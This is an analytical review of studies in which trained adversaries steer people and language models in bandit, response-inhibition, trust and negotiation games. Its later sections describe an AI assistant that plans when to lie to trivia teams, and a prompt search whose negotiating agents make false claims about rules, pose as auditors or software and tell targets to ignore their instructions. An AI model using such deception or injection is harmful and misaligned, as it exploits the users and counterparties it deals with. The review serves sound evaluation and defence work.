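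Simulations against the learner model show how the adversary sets this up. In one, it starts with an unbroken run of rewards on the wanted side. Once the player has settled there, the adversary begins to use up the unwanted side's rewards on trials when the player isn't choosing that side. It also rewards the wanted side less often, because occasional rewards keep the player there and the rest will be useful later. When the player strays, the adversary briefly rewards the wanted side more often to bring the player back. In another simulation, the player tends to try the unwanted side, find nothing and go straight back. The adversary places a reward on the unwanted side for the next trial, when the player has just left.

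Against Q-learners, the adversary used rewards more sparingly. In the first half, it placed only a few on the wanted side and none on the other, which kept the probability of a wanted choice at around 70 to 80 percent. It placed most of the unwanted side's rewards near the end, while rewarding the wanted side more often to offset any that the player found.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied how adversarial reward schedules change people's responses. They fitted four-unit recurrent networks and calculated the preference a player would settle at if the same event kept repeating. For unrewarded choices of one option, this preference moved from near indifference (−0.24 on a log-odds scale) to +1.11, or odds of about three to one. They report no significant change for rewarded choices. Adversarial schedules may therefore work mainly by changing how people respond when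 a choice goes unrewarded.

### The choice-engineering competition

The bandit task and the data from 484 people came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They invited researchers to submit reward schedules that would steer people towards one of two options, with the same 100 trials and 25 rewards per side. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which was fixed in advance like an open-loop adversary, or a dynamic one, which used a program to assign the next rewards based on the person's choices so far, like a closed-loop adversary. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice would steer people better than psychological rules of thumb.

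Their own simulations suggested that a model helps only if it matches the learner. A simple static schedule, with all the wanted side's rewards at the beginning and all the other side's at the end, led Q-learners to choose the wanted side 55 percent of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learners reached 64 percent, and a dynamic one reached 70 percent. Schedules optimised for a different model of choice reached 53 and 52 percent, less than the simple schedule.

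The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote the winning program, RaCaS, which they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It used no trained network. According to the team's own account, *Behind RaCaS*, colleagues who tried their static schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that people enjoy a pattern they can follow, so they wrote a program to supply one only on the side they wanted people to choose.

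RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target option, then every third, fourth and fifth as the session goes on, before shortening the intervals again. If the player chooses the other option, the pattern stops until the player commits to the target again. RaCaS places the other option's rewards on trials when the target is also due for a reward, or leaves them until the end. Its designers arrived by intuition at the same way of hiding rewards that the trained adversary had found.

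People chose the wanted option 69.8 percent of the time under RaCaS, averaged over two nearly identical versions and 262 players. The trained adversary's 70 percent is about the same, though it came from a separate experiment, and samples of this size would make a true difference of three points either way hard to detect. The best static schedule in the competition scored about five points less than RaCaS, so by this standard, reacting to individual players adds about five points over a well-designed fixed schedule. Comparing the trained adversary with 50 percent therefore makes it look more impressive than it should.

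So in a game this simple, careful designers could match a trained adversary. Training still has the advantage that it needs only records of play and an objective, without anyone first having the right idea about human psychology, and the same procedure can be repeated on a different task.

The competition data also show that steering a player's choices differs from taking the player's money. Under RaCaS, people collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have found by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the sides collected 28, and the rest collected 24.6. The competition offered no incentive to reduce anyone's earnings, but people who stayed with the pattern missed rewards on the other side.

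### Errors in a response-inhibition task

The second experiment tests self-control and has no economic content, but it shows what an open-loop adversary can do. People see 350 pictures in quick succession. Nine in ten are "go" pictures, such as an orange circle, for which they should press the space bar. The rest are "no-go" pictures, such as a blue triangle, for which they should do nothing. The adversary orders the pictures to cause as many errors as possible, without changing how many of each kind appear.

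Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 770 people who had seen the no-go pictures at random points. The adversary received only the trial number and the count of each kind of picture so far. It ran in the player's web browser, because the trials came too quickly for messages to travel to a server and back.

The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random ordering, an increase of about 23 percent. In both conditions, the researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. This probably makes the effect look slightly smaller than it was, since the people most affected by the adversary would have been the most likely to be excluded.

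In the ordinary data, people made more mistakes on no-go pictures late in the task, and the adversary placed more of these pictures towards the end, though it still placed some earlier. The researchers suggest that a dense cluster would have helped people, because they would have had to stay alert only for a short time.

### A trustee trained to keep or to share

The third experiment is the closest to a negotiation between economic agents. It uses a ten-round trust game like the one in which DeepSeek-R1 faced receivers with fixed rates of return, except that the receiver can now adapt. A person plays the sender, or investor, and has 20 units to send or keep in each round. The adversary plays the receiver, or trustee, and returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled sum. The investor loses a quarter of what they sent if the trustee returns 25 percent, and makes a 50 percent profit if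 it returns 50 percent.

As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, reasoning back from the last round rules out cooperation in equilibrium, so investors send nothing and the trustee earns zero. Real investors do send money, and 232 people who played against a trustee whose repayments were random generally sent more after a larger repayment. To make a profit, a trustee therefore has to repay enough that investors keep sending money, but each repayment reduces what it keeps.

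Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to these 232 people and trained two adversaries on it. The first received as its reward in each round whatever it kept:

reward = 3 × investment − repayment

The second adversary's objective was a fair division. It received no reward until the end of round ten, when it received a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the two players' total earnings.

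The profit-maximising trustee played 209 people. It began with high repayments, reduced them sharply once investors had begun to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 percent to encourage them. A fixed-rate receiver cannot test an agent against this strategy, which the adversary learned in training without anyone writing it down. The adversary earned significantly more than both the random trustee and the fairness-seeking one.

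The fairness-seeking trustee played 155 people and ended with a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the other two. It could not equalize earnings in every round. An investor who sends x units keeps 20 − x, and the trustee receives 3x, so the trustee can match the investor only if 3x is at least 20 − x, or x is at least 5. When investments were lower, the adversary repaid generously in the early rounds to raise later investments, even though this temporarily widened the gap. Once investors were sending about 10 units, it returned around 30 percent, which left each side with roughly 20.

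Early in the game, both trustees repay low investments generously to build trust, so an investor would find it hard to tell them apart until later. *Learning to Lie* uses a similar two-stage method in a team setting. An AI assistant first learns a model of how three people's trust in it changes as they answer trivia questions together, then uses the model to mislead them.

### Why people were harder to steer than their model

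In the bandit task, the adversary steered the learner model 76.4 percent of the time and people 70 percent of the time. This gap is unlikely to be chance. Judging from the published figures for RaCaS, individual players' percentages there had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the spread was similar here, the average over 157 people has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the gap is more than four times that.

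Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who played against the adversary. They report no control group that could test this, such as new recruits playing under the old schedules. If the learner model had predicted the new recruits' choices as well as it predicted the original players', a difference in population would be an unlikely cause. The trust game gives some reason to look for another explanation, since its adversaries also did slightly worse against people than against the learner model, although the researchers recruited both groups of investors through Mechanical Turk.

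The other explanation is covariate shift, in which a model makes predictions for situations distributed differently from those in its training data. The 484 people had played under static schedules, where rewards did not depend on their choices. A closed-loop adversary creates histories that such schedules rarely produce. For example, if a static schedule scatters 25 rewards at random over one side's 100 trials, someone who tries that side 20 times will find no rewards about once in 670 sessions, so a dataset of 484 people may not contain a single example. An adversary that hides rewards steers play toward this kind of history, and the learner model has to predict how people would react to it with little or no data.

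With Q-learners the gap was only 0.4 points, even though their adversary also hid most of the unwanted rewards, on a different schedule. So covariate shift doesn't always do much damage. But a Q-learner follows one short rule in every situation, so a network that learns the rule from ordinary play can apply it to unusual histories too. Human behavior is less uniform, and the researchers had data from half as many humans as Q-learners.

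Training an adversary on the learner model tends to make the model's errors worse, because the adversary earns the most reward by favoring histories in which the model overstates how easily people can be steered. The researchers then picked, out of 162 versions, the adversary that scored best against the same learner model. Averaging over 2,000 simulations removes most of the luck from that choice but does not correct the model's errors. They kept the networks small to limit the problem. They also propose refitting the learner model to the choices people make against the adversary, training a new adversary, and repeating the process. They expect this to converge in many cases but did not try it.

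None of this can inflate the 70 percent, which was measured on real people. But an inaccurate learner model can cause the adversary to miss weaknesses that people have and the model lacks. People's attraction to patterns, which RaCaS exploits, could be one of them. The players in the training data may never have encountered a pattern that lengthened while they stayed on one side and broke off when they left. If so, the learner model had no examples of how people respond to such a pattern, and an adversary trained on that model would have had little chance of discovering that it works.

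## The same method applied to language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, repeated the procedure of Dezfouli and colleagues with language models in place of people. For each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, they fitted a learner model and trained an adversary against it by deep Q-learning. Newer models replaced all four long ago, so the experiments are more useful as an example of how to interpret such scores than as a guide to current systems.

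### Steering models that rarely switch

In the bandit task, the language model plays a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y in each of 100 trials and finds either gold or nothing. The prompt lists its earlier visits and their results. In the recordings of ordinary play, each planet yielded gold at random with 25 percent probability. The adversary again had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each planet, and it tried to steer the model toward Planet X.

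| Target | Chose X under random rewards | Chose X against the adversary | Switching after an unrewarded choice: percentage points below people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 10 to 17 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | 35 to 45 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | 39 to 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | 38 to 45 |

GPT-3.5 was about as easy to steer as people, who chose the target side 70 percent of the time against their own adversary. The other three models chose X almost every time. In ordinary play, they explored briefly, settled on a planet once it had produced a reward, and then rarely left it, even after a run of failures.

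This persistence helps the adversary in two ways. First, the adversary only has to influence the opening trials, which it does by rewarding X heavily so that the model's first success comes there. Second, the model rarely chooses Y, so the adversary can easily waste the 25 rewards it must place there. GPT-3.5 sometimes went back to Y, so its adversary had to save rewards on X to draw it back, and GPT-3.5 began switching again when those rewards ran out.

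Even under random rewards, the models mostly stuck to one planet within a session, which the averages don't show. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 favored X in some sessions and Y in others, with an average consistency of 0.94. If that means 94 percent of choices were for the favored planet, DeepSeek-V3's 62 percent corresponds to settling on X in about 64 percent of sessions and on Y in the rest. The adversary only had to change which planet the model settled on in about a third of the sessions, without making it more persistent.

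As with people under RaCaS, steering reduced these models' total rewards very little, because a player who chooses X in every trial still collects all 25 of X's rewards.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, the same group (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) later gave the same prompt to three newer models, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model, without an adversary. With sampling randomness at its lowest setting, the models switched after only 3 to 9 percent of unrewarded choices. In 90 to 97 percent of sessions, they chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time. The newer models therefore still showed the persistence that the adversaries had used, but whether an adversary could steer them as easily has not been tested.

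Wang, Ward and Zhang explain the persistence with a learning rule of the same kind as Q-learning, where V is a planet's estimated reward:

V ← V + A(r − V)

P(Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ[V(Y) − V(X)]))

Here r is the reward, A is the learning rate, and τ controls how reliably the player picks the planet with the higher value. When both planets were equally rewarding, the fitted learning rates were low (0.09 to 0.22) and τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

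The fitted equation predicts far more switching between planets than the models showed. If a reward counts as 1, a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. A player who has found nothing on the other planet then stays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.25)), or about 78 percent, and switches 22 percent of the time. Either the limit on τ was too low, or the models tend to repeat their last choice whether or not it was rewarded. Wang, Ward and Zhang list both possibilities for future work. The difference matters to an adversary because rewards placed after the opening trials have little effect on a player that repeats its choices regardless.

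### Did the adversary need training?

Zhang and colleagues compared their trained adversaries only with random rewards. A stronger comparison would be a simple schedule fixed in advance, such as the one Dan and Loewenstein tried on Q-learners, which put all of X's rewards in the first 25 trials and all of Y's in the last 25.

That schedule had little effect on Q-learners, but it should work much better on a persistent player. A player that guesses at random until its first reward and then always repeats the rewarded choice would visit Y once on average before trying X, finding a reward there and staying. It would therefore choose X in about 99 trials out of 100. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are less extreme, but they resemble this player enough that the simple schedule might have matched the 93 to 95 percent that the trained adversaries achieved. Without that comparison, the scores show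 that the models are easy to steer, but not that steering them requires an optimised opponent. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a competition that provided this kind of comparison for people.

The names and order of the options also complicate the results. Both planets gave equal rewards in the recordings, so GPT-3.5 and Gemini-1.5's consistent preference for Y must come from something in the prompt, such as the letter or its position. This preference worked against the adversary, so it cannot explain the adversary's success with these two models. But such preferences can change between versions. Gemini-2.5 chose X 61 percent of the time at the lowest randomness setting, and all three newer models almost always visited X first.

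If a model starts on planet X, an adversary whose target is X only has to reward the first visit, while an adversary whose target is Y has to wait for the model to switch. If the model switches after 3 percent of unrewarded choices from the start, that wait averages about 33 trials, or a third of the session. An adversary's score against the newer models could therefore depend heavily on which planet the tester chose as the target.

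Neither study swapped the planets to measure this effect. In Wang, Ward and Zhang's second condition, one planet gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. At their best settings, the models collected about 73 to 74 rewards, close to the 75 that a perfectly informed player could expect, but the better planet was always X, where the models started anyway. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a simple remedy, rotating the order of the options in every task. A test with an adversary should also make each option the target in half the sessions.

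Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether an adversary trained on one model works on another. In the human study, adversaries lost most of their effect when moved between people and Q-learners. Transfer among GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 seems more likely, since their adversaries all learned to reward X heavily at first and only occasionally afterward. GPT-3.5 required a different approach. If one adversary worked on several models, a tester could reuse it on a new model without first fitting a new learner model. Running each adversary on all four targets would have been an easy way to test for transfer.

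### Earnings in the trust game

The trust game follows the rules of the human study, with 20 units per round for ten rounds and the same five repayment levels. The language model is the investor and the adversary is the trustee. Zhang and colleagues fitted each learner model to 200 games against a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained a profit-maximising and a fairness-seeking adversary for each model, and ran 50 games for each pairing.

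The profit-maximising adversary earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with the 273 its counterpart earned from people. Against Gemini-1.5, it earned 205 units to the model's 224, and it also earned less than GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 when it played them.

An investor who never sends anything keeps 10 × 20 = 200 units, which is its security value. A trustee can take at most 10 × 60 = 600 units, if the investor sends everything and gets nothing back. The adversary took 63 percent of that maximum from GPT-3.5, 46 percent from people and 34 percent from Gemini-1.5.

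The trustee's earnings alone do not reveal whether the investor lost money. If I is the total investment and R the total repayment, the two players earn

investor = 200 − I + R

trustee = 3I − R

and together they earn 200 + 2I. Gemini-1.5 and its adversary earned 429 between them, so Gemini-1.5 must have invested 114.5 units and received 138.5 back, about 40 percent of the tripled amount. It finished 24 units above what it would have had by keeping everything. By that standard, the adversary did it no harm.

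Gemini-1.5 started with 200 units and finished with 224, while the adversary, as trustee, started with nothing and finished with 205. The adversary therefore took 90 percent of the 229-unit surplus that trading created. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini-1.5 was resilient against exploitation, but although it avoided a loss, it bargained weakly over the gains.

For GPT-3.5, the only available figure is the 377 units the trustee kept. GPT-3.5 would have had to invest almost 19 of its 20 units per round on average to get back as much as it sent and finish with at least 200. Zhang and colleagues describe it as investing heavily despite low repayments, so it very probably lost money.

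GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 limited their losses by investing little. An investor who sends 5 units per round can lose at most 50 over the game, and the trustee can take at most 150, however skilled it is. A program that always sends 5 has the same protection without judging the trustee at all. Good judgement would mean sending more to trustees who repay more.

In the games against the random trustee, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely invested more than 10 units, even after a repayment of 80 to 100 percent. Investing so little was a mistake, because this trustee returned half of the tripled amount on average, or 1.5 units for each unit sent. Sending all 20 units every round would have earned 300 on average, while an investor who never sends more than 10 can expect at most 250. DeepSeek-V3 also changed its investments the least in response to repayments, which was not in itself a mistake because the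 last repayment carried no information about the next one.

Both models steadily reduced their investments with the fairness-seeking trustee, which lowered both sides' earnings. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise fairness, but the arithmetic does not clearly support that interpretation. An investment of x creates a total of 20 + 2x for the round, so an equal split gives each player 10 + x. The investor does better than keeping its 20 units only if x is above 10. These two models sent too little to gain even from a perfectly fair trustee, and they would have had to invest more to discover that larger investments were profitable.

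As in the bandit task, the only untrained opponent played at random. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses trustees that follow fixed types, and a sensible script like that would have been harder to beat. For example, a trustee could return half of what it received for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If Gemini-1.5 had invested its average of 11.45 units every round, this script would have earned about 189 units, not far below the trained adversary's 205. Gemini-1.5 responded strongly to high repayments, so it might well have invested more, which would have raised the script's earnings.

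The models also rank differently on the two tasks. GPT-3.5 was the hardest to steer between planets and lost the most to the profit-maximising trustee, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were easy to steer and gave up little money. Zhang and colleagues attribute both of GPT-3.5's results to its willingness to explore. That is hard to reconcile with their description of it as insensitive to repayments, since a model learns little from exploring if it ignores the results. A tester who ran only one of the tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer to trust with money.

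### An assistant that plans when to lie

*Learning to Lie* used a similar method against teams and also compared people with language models. In 25 rounds of trivia, three students and an AI assistant each gave an answer. Each student then divided one unit of influence among the four of them, and the team's score was the total influence given to correct answers, up to 3 per round. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. For the last 15, its objective was to lower the team's score, whereas the trustee's was to maximise its own profit.

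A lie can cost the team points now, but it also lowers the assistant's influence later. The researchers used two models of this effect. The first comes from psychology and treats trust as a random quantity with the distribution

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

where n_s and n_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers, and the weights w_s and w_f determine how much each kind counts. If both weights are 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. One more wrong answer lowers it to 0.69, while one more right answer raises it to only 0.77. The second model is a small neural network that predicts how the students will divide their influence, based mainly on everyone's record over the last five rounds.

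Before each answer, a planning algorithm simulated future rounds with one of these models and chose whether the assistant would tell the truth or lie. It looked ahead to the end of the game with the psychological model and five rounds ahead with the network. When the assistant lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far if that student was wrong in the current round, which made the lie more believable.

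The network-based attack significantly lowered the scores of the 13 teams that faced it (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the other attack also scored lower, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05), which suggests that an adversary is more effective when it has a better model of its target, although the two attacks also differed in their reward functions and planning horizons. The students learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done much of its damage.

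Part of the damage required no manipulation. Suppose a team always gives its three members and the assistant equal influence, so its trust can't be manipulated. If the assistant's accuracy falls from 75 percent to zero, the team loses a quarter of 75 percent, or about 19 percent of the available points. The experiment didn't include an assistant that lied at random or in every round, so it can't separate the effect of well-timed lies from the effect of losing a useful helper.

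The researchers replayed the recorded games to four language models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model saw everyone's past accuracy, the team's chat and the current answers, but not the trivia questions, which it might have been able to answer itself. It then divided the influence in the students' place. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better than the students, and the other three scored slightly worse. The attacks significantly lowered the scores of all four models.

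The replay tests whether the attack transfers, because the assistant had planned its lies using models of human trust. It would have lied in the same rounds however much influence the language models gave it, since its decisions depended only on who had been right. An adversary fitted to the language models' own allocations could have done more damage. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most points. The researchers suggest that long chains of reasoning amplify an early error, but they acknowledge that these models may simply have had more points to lose, since they scored higher without the attack.

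Later models are good at judging reliability from a track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked out the most reliable of several peers more than 85 percent of the time on a set of hard science questions. This ability should help against a careless liar, but it helps less against an assistant that weighs every lie against the trust it would lose, because such an assistant can keep a good record until it has the most to gain from lying.

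## An opponent found by searching over prompts for profit

An adversary that only decides which planet to reward or how much to repay can try each of its moves many times. A negotiator also has to choose its words, and there are too many possible messages to try them all. Wang and colleagues therefore use a language model, GPT-5.2, as the opponent. It can already bargain in plain English, so they keep its weights fixed and search for the instructions that earn it the most from a particular target.

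### The four games

In every game, two players alternate for at most ten turns, and neither is told the other's costs or valuation. Each player's surplus, s, depends on the game.

| Game | Surplus | Parameters | Most the attacker can earn | Most it can earn if the target takes no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | s = u − c for each player if they agree on shares u that add up to R, otherwise 0 | R = 100, c = 30 each | 70 | 40 |
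| First-price auction | s = v − b for the winner, 0 for the loser | v = 30 each | 30 | 30 |
| Bilateral trade | s = v − p for the buyer and p − c for the seller if they agree on a price p, otherwise 0 | v = 80, c = 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Provision-point game | s = v − x for each player if the contributions x reach C, otherwise 0 | v = 70 each, C = 100 | 70 | 40 |

In the auction, each player submits one sealed bid b, and the higher bidder gets the item and pays its own bid. In the published examples of bilateral trade, the attacker is a buyer who wants to rent a graphics processor for a day. In the provision-point game, the players are like two neighbors deciding whether to pay for a shared road. Each secretly commits an amount, and both get their money back if the total is below 100.

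In three of the games, an attacker can earn up to 40 points by bargaining hard, but it can earn more only if the target makes a mistake. In the bargaining game, 40 points is the whole surplus from a deal. An attacker who knew the target's cost and could make the final offer might get nearly all of it from a rational target, since a small gain is better than nothing. But if the attacker earns more than 40, the target has accepted a loss it could have avoided by refusing. The same limit applies to trade (80 − 40) and to the provision-point game (70 + 70 − 100).

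In the auction, by contrast, the loser pays nothing, so a target that bids too low misses a gain but doesn't lose money. Wang and colleagues treat an attacker surplus above 25 as a sign of exploitation, because the item is worth 30 and the attacker must have won it with a bid below 5. The target could have outbid the attacker and kept most of the item's value.

### How the search works

The search adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method for finding prompts that make a chatbot break its safety rules. It runs as follows:

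1. Start with one or more sets of instructions for the opponent.
2. Write three variants of each set, changing how the opponent talks but not the format of its offers.
3. Have each variant play K games against the frozen target, and score it by its average surplus, (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)/K.
4. Keep the four variants with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds in all, then return the best variant.

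TAP normally uses a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Here the game's payoff replaces that judgment, and the search keeps any wording that earns a higher payoff.

This is a small search. It tests 48 variants if it starts from a single prompt (three in the first round, nine in the second and 12 in each of the last three) and 60 if it starts from four. Wang and colleagues don't report K, but even at 20 games per variant, the search would need at most 1,200 games against each target, far fewer than Dezfouli and colleagues simulated for their bandit adversary.

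In the published pseudocode, each round also discards the prompts it started from, even if they scored higher than all their variants. The search can therefore lose its best prompt. A larger search that kept good prompts might well find stronger attackers, so the scores are lower bounds on what GPT-5.2 could earn with the right instructions.

After the search, the opponent played 20 new games against the target with the winning prompt and 20 with the original, so lucky results during the search do not inflate the final scores.

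### Results for six targets

The table gives the attacker's average surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Bargaining | Auction | Trade | Provision-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 17.25 → 39.0 |
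| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 9.15 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 19.75 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 7.62 → 16.8 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The attacker earned more after the search in all 24 pairings, and it did best against GPT-OSS-120B in every game. In bargaining, it took 95 of the 100 points every time. GPT-OSS-120B got 5 points against a cost of 30, so it lost 25 points per game when it would have lost nothing by refusing. In the provision-point game, the attacker contributed nothing, and GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it. In the auction, the attacker paid 0.85 on average for an item worth 30, for an average profit of 29.15. It must have won all 20 games, because with 19 wins its profit could have averaged at most 28.5.

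Twelve of the 18 averages in the other three games are above 40, so the target lost money on average in those pairings. An average below 40 can come from ordinary hard bargaining. In trade, for example, if every game ended in a deal, GPT-5.2 sold for about 43, a poor price but still above its cost of 40.

The search's contribution is harder to judge because the original prompt was plain. It gave the rules, the role, the private value and the format for offers, and told the model to maximise its payoff. The optimised attackers have tactical instructions, many of which involve lying. Someone could have written such instructions by hand, as *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) did for a simulated market, with six manipulation strategies that businesses could put in their descriptions. If Wang and colleagues had also run a few handwritten deceptive prompts, we could see how much the search adds beyond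 allowing the opponent to deceive.

### What the average hides about GPT-5.2

In bargaining, GPT-5.2 made an average loss of 13.1, even though the attacker's average surplus of 39.1 was just below 40. The two players' surpluses add up to 40 in a game that ends in a deal and to zero in one that doesn't. Since the two averages add up to 26, the players must have reached a deal in 26/40 of the games, or 13 out of 20.

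Dividing the totals by 13 gives the result of a typical deal:

attacker: 39.1 × 20/13 ≈ 60

GPT-5.2: −13.1 × 20/13 ≈ −20

So GPT-5.2 walked away without a deal in seven games and accepted about 10 of the 100 points in the other 13. This reading fits the 95 percent interval that Wang and colleagues report, about 13.8 points on either side of the average, which is what 13 results of 60 and seven of zero would give.

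For the other five targets, the two averages add up to exactly 40, so every game ended in a deal. The attacker earned 42.4 points per game against Kimi-K2, slightly more than against GPT-5.2, but Kimi-K2 lost only 2.4. GPT-5.2 would come first if the six models were ranked by how little the attacker earned, but a user who wanted to avoid losses would be much better off with Kimi-K2.

The seven failed games also show why the profit objective can favor risky demands. Demanding a deal worth 60 points earns the attacker more on average than a guaranteed 20 if the target accepts more than a third of the time, and GPT-5.2 accepted about two thirds of the time.

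Wang and colleagues label their 95 percent intervals as intervals for the gain from optimisation, but all 24 surround the average score after optimisation. For GPT-5.2 in bargaining, the gain is 18.85, which falls outside the printed interval of 25.28 to 52.92. If the scores before optimisation varied little, the correct interval is roughly 5 to 33. The p-values appear to test the gain, and the largest is 0.023, so the mislabelling doesn't overturn the finding that the attackers improved, though it makes some of the estimated gains look more precise than they are.

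### Tactics that earned more

To identify the optimised attackers' tactics, Wang and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages by wording and had a language model label the groups. Several are familiar from human bargaining. The attacker opens with an extreme demand and then offers a short menu of slightly less extreme ones. It mentions a rival offer that is about to expire, or asks for the target's lowest acceptable price while raising its own bid in small steps. In the provision-point game, it claims a firm limit on what it can contribute and later raises it. In the auction, it proposes that both sides bid low and then bids higher than it suggested.

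Other messages make false claims about the game itself. The attacker says the display shows the two players' shares swapped, that high bids will be invalid, or that a fault may stop later contributions from registering. It also poses as an auditor or as part of the testing software, and threatens penalties for further haggling.

*EvoEmo* (2025) had already found some of these tactics through an evolutionary search over the emotions a negotiator expresses. Its sellers, also selected for payoff, came to invent deadlines and scarcity and to make false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. Both searches thus produced pressure and lies while rewarding only the outcome.

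Anchoring can occur without optimisation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements between ordinary language-model negotiators. The models could infer what the other side valued but did not reliably use this knowledge to get better terms.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues, seems to contradict this, since its models resisted anchoring and appeals to authority. But the paper looked mainly for deals that were worse than walking away. An extreme opening offer can move the price a long way before the target makes a loss, so a model can resist anchoring by that measure and still get a bad deal.

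To find attacks another way, Huang and colleagues had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining strategies, without optimising them against a particular target. Many were absurd, such as one in which the buyer's payment algorithm supposedly cannot go above a certain price. The seller in their game had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer. When GPT-5 bargained with itself 1,000 times without special strategies, neither side made a loss. When the buyer used the generated strategies, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5 percent of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 percent and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent.

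How much risk the 0.5 percent figure represents depends on how the losses are distributed across strategies. If about 150 of the 30,000 strategies work every time, a counterparty needs to find only one to use in every deal. If every strategy works once in 200 games, a search has no better strategy to find. Replaying the successful strategies would distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues' attackers did have to succeed repeatedly, because the search ranked them by their averages and then tested the winner in 20 new games.

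### Bargaining tactics or injected instructions?

Wang and colleagues conclude that their attacker relies mainly on negotiation tactics such as urgency and plausible constraints rather than on prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party misleading a model by placing malicious instructions in its conversation. The opponent in these games is a third party because the target is supposed to follow its own user's instructions.

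The appendix does not support the conclusion well. It sorts the attackers' messages into 21 groups and gives an example of each. In six of the examples, the attacker tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions or strategy, which is the classic form of prompt injection. In five more groups, the attacker poses as an official or as part of the software. Nine groups contain recognisable bargaining, some of it dishonest. In the remaining group, the attacker imposes a rigid procedure for coordinating contributions, which falls somewhere between bargaining and the other tactics. All four examples that Wang and colleagues chose for the main text include false claims about the rules, the scoring or the software.

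Wang and colleagues do not report how often the attackers used each tactic or how much it earned, and neither can be inferred from a count of groups. The scores give some indication. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 points in every bargaining game, and the only printed example with a split that extreme uses a false claim about how the software displays the shares. In most of the provision-point examples that ask the target to pay the full 100, the attacker poses as an official or a system. But the printed example of ordinary haggling in the trade game reaches an offer of 55, which would give the seller a profit of 15. The largest losses therefore probably came from false claims and false authority, although confirming this would require a breakdown of profit by tactic.

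The type of message may not matter to a company that has lost money. Wang and colleagues define an adversary by its effect on the outcome, so all of these attacks count equally. OpenAI also describes the boundary as increasingly blurred. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering more than simple commands to override instructions.

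The distinction does matter for deciding what the test measured. A target might accept 5 points because it believes its opponent's claim that the display has swapped the shares. If the claim were true, the target would get 95, and accepting would be an excellent decision. Its mistake was to believe its opponent about the rules, so the result is little evidence of how well it weighs offers.

It also affects how far the results apply outside the test. The targets were being tested, so a notice about scoring was more believable to them than it would be to a purchasing agent at work. The targets' prompts, as Wang and colleagues describe them, did not warn that the opponent might send false notices. A business could mark the other side's messages as untrusted, or have ordinary software check every price against cost. Either measure might stop many of the false notices, but neither would help an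 agent that sells for 43 when it could have got 60.

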